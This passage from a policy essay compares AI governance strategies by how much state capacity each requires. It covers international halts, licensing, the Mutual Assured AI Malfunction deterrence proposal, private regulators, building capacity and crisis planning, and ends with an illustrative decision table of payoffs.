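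| Threat of sabotage | Noticing, deciding, restraining itself | A state misses the dangerous project or attacks a harmless one |
| Private governance | Deciding, some enforcing | Nobody disciplines a lax private regulator |
| Building capacity before regulating | Deciding, mobilising resources | The experts arrive too late or never |
| Faster government use of AI | Mobilising resources, restraining itself | Agencies fall behind, then install unsafe systems in a hurry |
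| Crisis planning | Noticing, deciding, mobilising resources | A plan exists but nobody can carry it out |

### Halts and licences

An international halt requires the most state capacity, because every major AI power has to inspect its rivals and control its own companies and agencies. A partly successful halt can leave a law-abiding country worse off than no halt. If American inspectors shut down every large training run at home while Chinese provinces ignored Beijing's orders, the United States would fall behind.

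Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sees no current path to global governance of AI, because the United States and China are rivals and international institutions are weakening. He also doubts that anyone could police what every country does with AI without worldwide surveillance. The surveillance objection is stronger against limits on using AI than against a halt on building the largest systems, because only a few companies can build those systems.

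Domestic licensing would require companies to get permission before developing or releasing a frontier model, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. It doesn't depend on foreign governments cooperating, but officials have to answer difficult technical questions quickly. Suppose an agency can examine ten models a year and companies submit fifteen. After two years, ten models are waiting and a new applicant faces a year's delay. Officials have to either hold up products worth billions or approve models they have barely examined.

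Even deciding which models need a licence is hard. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a threshold can go out of date. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold in SB 1047. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set the definition and update it. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, partly because developers now alter their models almost weekly.

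Ball also worries that every profession that AI threatens would lobby a central regulator. Lawyers, doctors or teachers could ask for a rule that one of them must check an AI system's work, whether or not the check made anyone safer. A regulator with few experts of its own would struggle to judge such requests, and would tend to defer to the AI companies on technical questions.

### Sabotage as deterrence

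Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that could work without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from trying to build superintelligence alone because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with spying on a developer's staff and office messages. A state could then secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often, and after that openly attack data centres and power plants with cyberweapons. Missile strikes on data centres come near the top, just below attacks or threats against targets unrelated to AI, though they think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect a project by burying it, since construction would take three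 to five times as long and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Deterrence requires very good intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the plan's supporters acknowledge. In an invented example, a country has 20 large data centres, one of which runs a project that its rival considers intolerable. The rival's spies have an 80% chance of flagging that one and a 10% chance of flagging each of the others. On average they flag 0.8 dangerous sites and 1.9 ordinary ones, so about 70% of attacks on flagged sites would hit an ordinary data centre. If inspections reduced the false alarm rate to 1%, that share would fall to about 19%.

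Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, which would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. They also suggest, while admitting that this is speculative, that AI systems might one day do the inspecting by reading a project's code on site and reporting only whether it broke the rules.

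*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by RAND, assesses the plan and its comparison with nuclear deterrence. Longterm Wiki lists the objections that critics at RAND and two other research organisations have raised between them: states can't observe enough, nobody has agreed where the red lines are, an attack could escalate, and AI differs fundamentally from nuclear weapons.

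MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in timing. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it can usually see missiles coming. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, over an AI system its rival hasn't finished building. It also has to stop once the attack has worked, and not use the delay to race ahead itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing the prospect of subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

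In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend a plan to deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They argue that capable nations would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. If so, governments have to choose between managing the threats well and managing them badly. A state with poor spies would manage them worst. If it could not secretly spoil a training run inside a rival's laboratory, it would have to start with attacks that are much more likely to cause a war.

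### Private regulators with a public supervisor

Ball would leave most of the work of regulating AI to private regulators. A legislature would create a commission to license them, and AI developers could choose whether to join a licensed regulator. A developer that joined would have to meet the regulator's safety standards and pass a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by somebody else's misuse of its models could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

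Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. To guard against this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove the legal protection from every developer that regulator had certified. Each developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator that was lenient with the others.

Only a confident government would carry out a threat as blunt as revoking a regulator's licence. If one regulator had certified four of the five largest American developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Officials would be tempted to overlook the regulator's failings, and the regulator would know they were. The commission would also need experts who could tell a good audit from a bad one. As Winter and Bullock point out, even the leading proposals for private governance depend on a highly competent government office.

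They add that a group of companies can't force a reckless competitor to follow its standards. Under Ball's plan, that competitor could decline to join. It would still face ordinary lawsuits, but mostly after somebody had been hurt.

Private regulation does have an advantage if the state is weak. Private regulators could raise money from donors if Congress refused to fund them, adopt new technology faster than most agencies, and keep testing models while officials disagreed about which department should be in charge.

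### Making the state stronger first

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation now but prepare to regulate well later. They call this radical optionality because governments would spend almost unlimited money to keep their options open. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that governments will have to oversee it eventually and will need years to learn how.

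Many of the measures they propose are small. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months. They propose protecting employees who warn the government about serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. They also suggest a reserve of private experts whom officials could call in during an emergency.

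A government needs some capacity before it can do even this. Winter and Bullock say the federal government has so far proved "totally incapable" of passing AI laws, yet they want Congress to pass a whistleblower law and make CAISI permanent by statute. They can fairly answer that a modest bipartisan bill is easier to pass than a licensing law. But their willingness to spend doesn't solve the problem, because leaders' attention may be scarcer than money. And if a testing agency takes four years to build and the dangerous systems arrive in three, even an unlimited budget won't get the agency ready in time.

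*The AI adoption gap*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, recommends that agencies use advanced AI themselves to keep up with the companies and AI agents they supervise. It calls for simpler purchasing, better data systems and more technical staff. If agencies wait, a crisis could later push them to install much more powerful systems with little testing and less bargaining power over the suppliers.

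Adopting AI quickly also has dangers. A supplier could influence policy through the systems it sells to officials, and rival countries might see faster adoption as a threat. When Forethought published the essay in 2025, the Department of Defense held 70–90% of federal AI contracts. If that pattern continued, faster adoption would strengthen the military much more than the agencies that check AI companies.

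The essay also includes plans for failure. If the federal government became largely ineffective, private auditors and institutions in other countries could take over some of its work. If it adopted AI in a panic, teams of outside experts could be ready to join agencies at short notice.

Crisis planners ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different emergencies, without trying to predict which one will happen. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses British pandemic planning to explain why. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government had not prepared for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

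The method starts with a varied set of AI crises and a list of capabilities, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power. For each crisis, raters judge whether a capability would help, whether a government could use it without preparing, and whether anything could replace it. The planners then choose a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in many crises and rarely backfire, while another might prepare only for the worst cases.

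A pilot assessment covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice, so its results are illustrative. All but one of the 13 usually needed preparation. In one scenario where people lost control of an AI system, the response needed 12 of the 13 at once. Partial preparation would help little in such a crisis. A government with an independent 90% chance of delivering each of 12 capabilities would deliver all of them only 28% of the time. To reach 80%, it would need about a 98% chance on each.

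Getting institutions to work together ranked near the top under most rules, so naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis would be an easy first step. Coordination ranked much lower when the raters counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Containing an AI system already in use ranked first under that rule, and a government can't acquire that ability by naming a lead agency.

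Mengesha and colleagues also criticise policies that assume a capable state. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents achieves little unless somebody in government can find the cause and contain the damage. They acknowledge that their own ratings assume a "generically competent government", so a real government would still have to check which of these capabilities it has.

### A test for consistency

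People who argue about AI strategy sometimes assume a weak state and a strong one in the same argument. They may say that officials are too clumsy to regulate AI companies, then rely on the same officials to win a race with China safely. To win safely, officials would have to judge whether models were under control, protect them from spies and stop a project when tests went badly, which is much of what a regulator would do.

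Supporters of a halt can make the opposite mistake. They may assume that a government could find and shut down every large training run in its territory but couldn't keep a secret project of its own going. A government with inspectors in every data centre would be unusually well placed to exempt one data centre from the halt.

Published arguments don't go as far as assuming a weak regulator in a strong state, but Ball's comes closest. He expects a central regulator to be short of money and slow to adopt technology, and cites the underfunded office that enforces chip export controls. He also says that every month matters in the competition with China, and he relies on a government commission to supervise the private regulators. But he doesn't claim that the government itself would win the race, and the commission would do much less than a central regulator. It would review applications, investigate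 failures and revoke licences, but not write technical standards. The weak point is revocation, which takes as much resolve as anything a central regulator would do.

Katzke and Futerman come close to contradicting themselves about the halt, but they do not, because their argument relies on the visibility of the data centres that superintelligence would need. That visibility makes secrecy difficult for any government, however competent.

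Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium treaty toothless because states couldn't verify it, yet they expect spies to find rival projects well enough for the threat of sabotage to deter them. The difference is partly justified, since a treaty partner wants assurance that nothing is hidden, while a saboteur needs to find only one target. They also think states would break a treaty that had no threat of force behind it. But if that threat persuaded states to accept reliable inspections, those inspections could also help verify a moratorium. Their argument is therefore stronger against a voluntary moratorium than against an enforced one.

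The general defence in all these cases is that capacity differs by task, which is true but easy to abuse. A fair test is to list the tasks a strategy needs the government to do and the tasks it says the government can't do. If the same task is on both lists, the author has to explain why it is easier in one place than in the other. Saying that the military is competent isn't enough, because an army that is good at cyberattacks may know little about whether an AI model is safe.

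### An illustrative decision table

A strategy can be consistent and still be a bad choice for the government that actually exists. Suppose someone has to choose without knowing which of three kinds of state they will face. A capable and cautious state can control AI development and wants to. A capable and racing state uses the same abilities to get ahead. A weak state can't do much either way. The payoffs below are illustrative:

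| Strategy | Capable and cautious | Capable and racing | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek an enforced slowdown | 10 | −4 | 1 |
| Rely on private safeguards | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Build state capacity first | 7 | −2 | 5 |

An enforced slowdown is very valuable if the state wants one. A state racing to develop frontier AI would resist a campaign for a slowdown and might punish the campaigners, and a weak state couldn't enforce one. Private safeguards do a moderate amount of good in all three cases. Building state capacity has the greatest advantage over the other strategies when the state is weak, but a racing state would use the new capacity for its own purposes.

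The best strategy depends on how likely each kind of state is. If the probabilities are 50%, 20% and 30%, for example, building capacity has an expected value of 0.5 × 7 − 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.6.

| Odds (cautious / racing / weak) | Slowdown | Private safeguards | Capacity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.3 | **3.7** | 3.3 |
| 50 / 20 / 30 | 4.5 | 3.8 | **4.6** |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | **5.4** | 3.8 | 4.8 |

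Three people who agreed on every payoff could therefore recommend three different strategies. The middle result is also so close that a small change in the odds would reverse it.

The best strategy here depends as much on the state's motive as on its capacity. With the chance of a weak state fixed at 30%, the state is 70% likely to be capable. Private safeguards are then best if the chance of a capable and cautious state is below 40%, building capacity is best between 40% and 52%, and a slowdown is best above 52%. Knowing exactly how likely the state is to be capable may therefore not be enough to choose a strategy.

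More state capacity doesn't necessarily favour a slowdown. If a capable state is equally likely to be cautious or racing, a slowdown is never the best choice. Even when the state is certain to be capable, a slowdown is worth 3, compared with 3.5 for private safeguards. The argument from competent states is right that a capable government with the wrong aims is a bad one to ask for a slowdown. But it rests on the assumption that those aims follow from competence, when in Washington they depend heavily on who is in office.

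In a RAND model of the AGI race, as in the two-state game described earlier, outcomes depend on a strategic choice about whether to accelerate. The decision table adds the possibility that a government can't carry out its choice. It doesn't account for the fact that people can combine strategies or that a campaign can change what a government wants.

It would also help to learn which kind of state exists before choosing a strategy. At equal odds, this would raise the average result from 3.7 to 6, the mean of 10, 3 and 5. This supports Winter and Bullock's preference for keeping options open, as long as the answer arrives in time to act on it.

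### Could a stronger state be more dangerous?

The negative payoffs for a racing state reflect a serious objection to building capacity. Inspectors could use records of where every AI chip is to enforce a halt, but a president could use the same records to seize chips for a military project. AGI could add to the danger. Bullock and colleagues examine automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion as one route to despotism. An obedient AI system would carry out unjust orders that a clerk might question or refuse.

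Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously. They leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of officials apparently abusing powers meant for wartime or foreign adversaries. They also suggest a law barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. Otherwise, they rely on oversight by elected leaders. This gives some protection against an overzealous agency, but White House oversight doesn't protect against abuses by the White House itself.

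They think a government is quite unlikely to do harm by becoming extremely good at testing models. This is less reassuring now that the NSA helps to design the government's hacking test, because an intelligence agency can use such a test to find out which model is best at breaking into computers, and then ask for that model.

But keeping the state weak would not remove the danger. Punishing a critic takes little capacity, and a government that understands AI poorly may use the crudest power it has when something goes wrong. Winter and Bullock argue that better-informed officials could respond to an emergency less forcefully. A weak government could also leave the "narrow corridor" on the other side by losing its authority to companies with AGI, and people would have little protection from whoever controlled the most powerful systems.

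The danger also depends on which capacities a government builds. A secret testing centre or a national stockpile of chips would greatly help a president who wanted to race. Whistleblower protections and published safety reports would help little, and auditors who reported to Congress might get in the way. At equal odds, building capacity scores higher than private safeguards in the decision table once its payoff under a racing state rises from −2 to above −1. For governments worried about misuse, Mengesha and colleagues' method includes a rule that counts a capability only if using it takes state money and effort but does not put anyone else's safety at risk.
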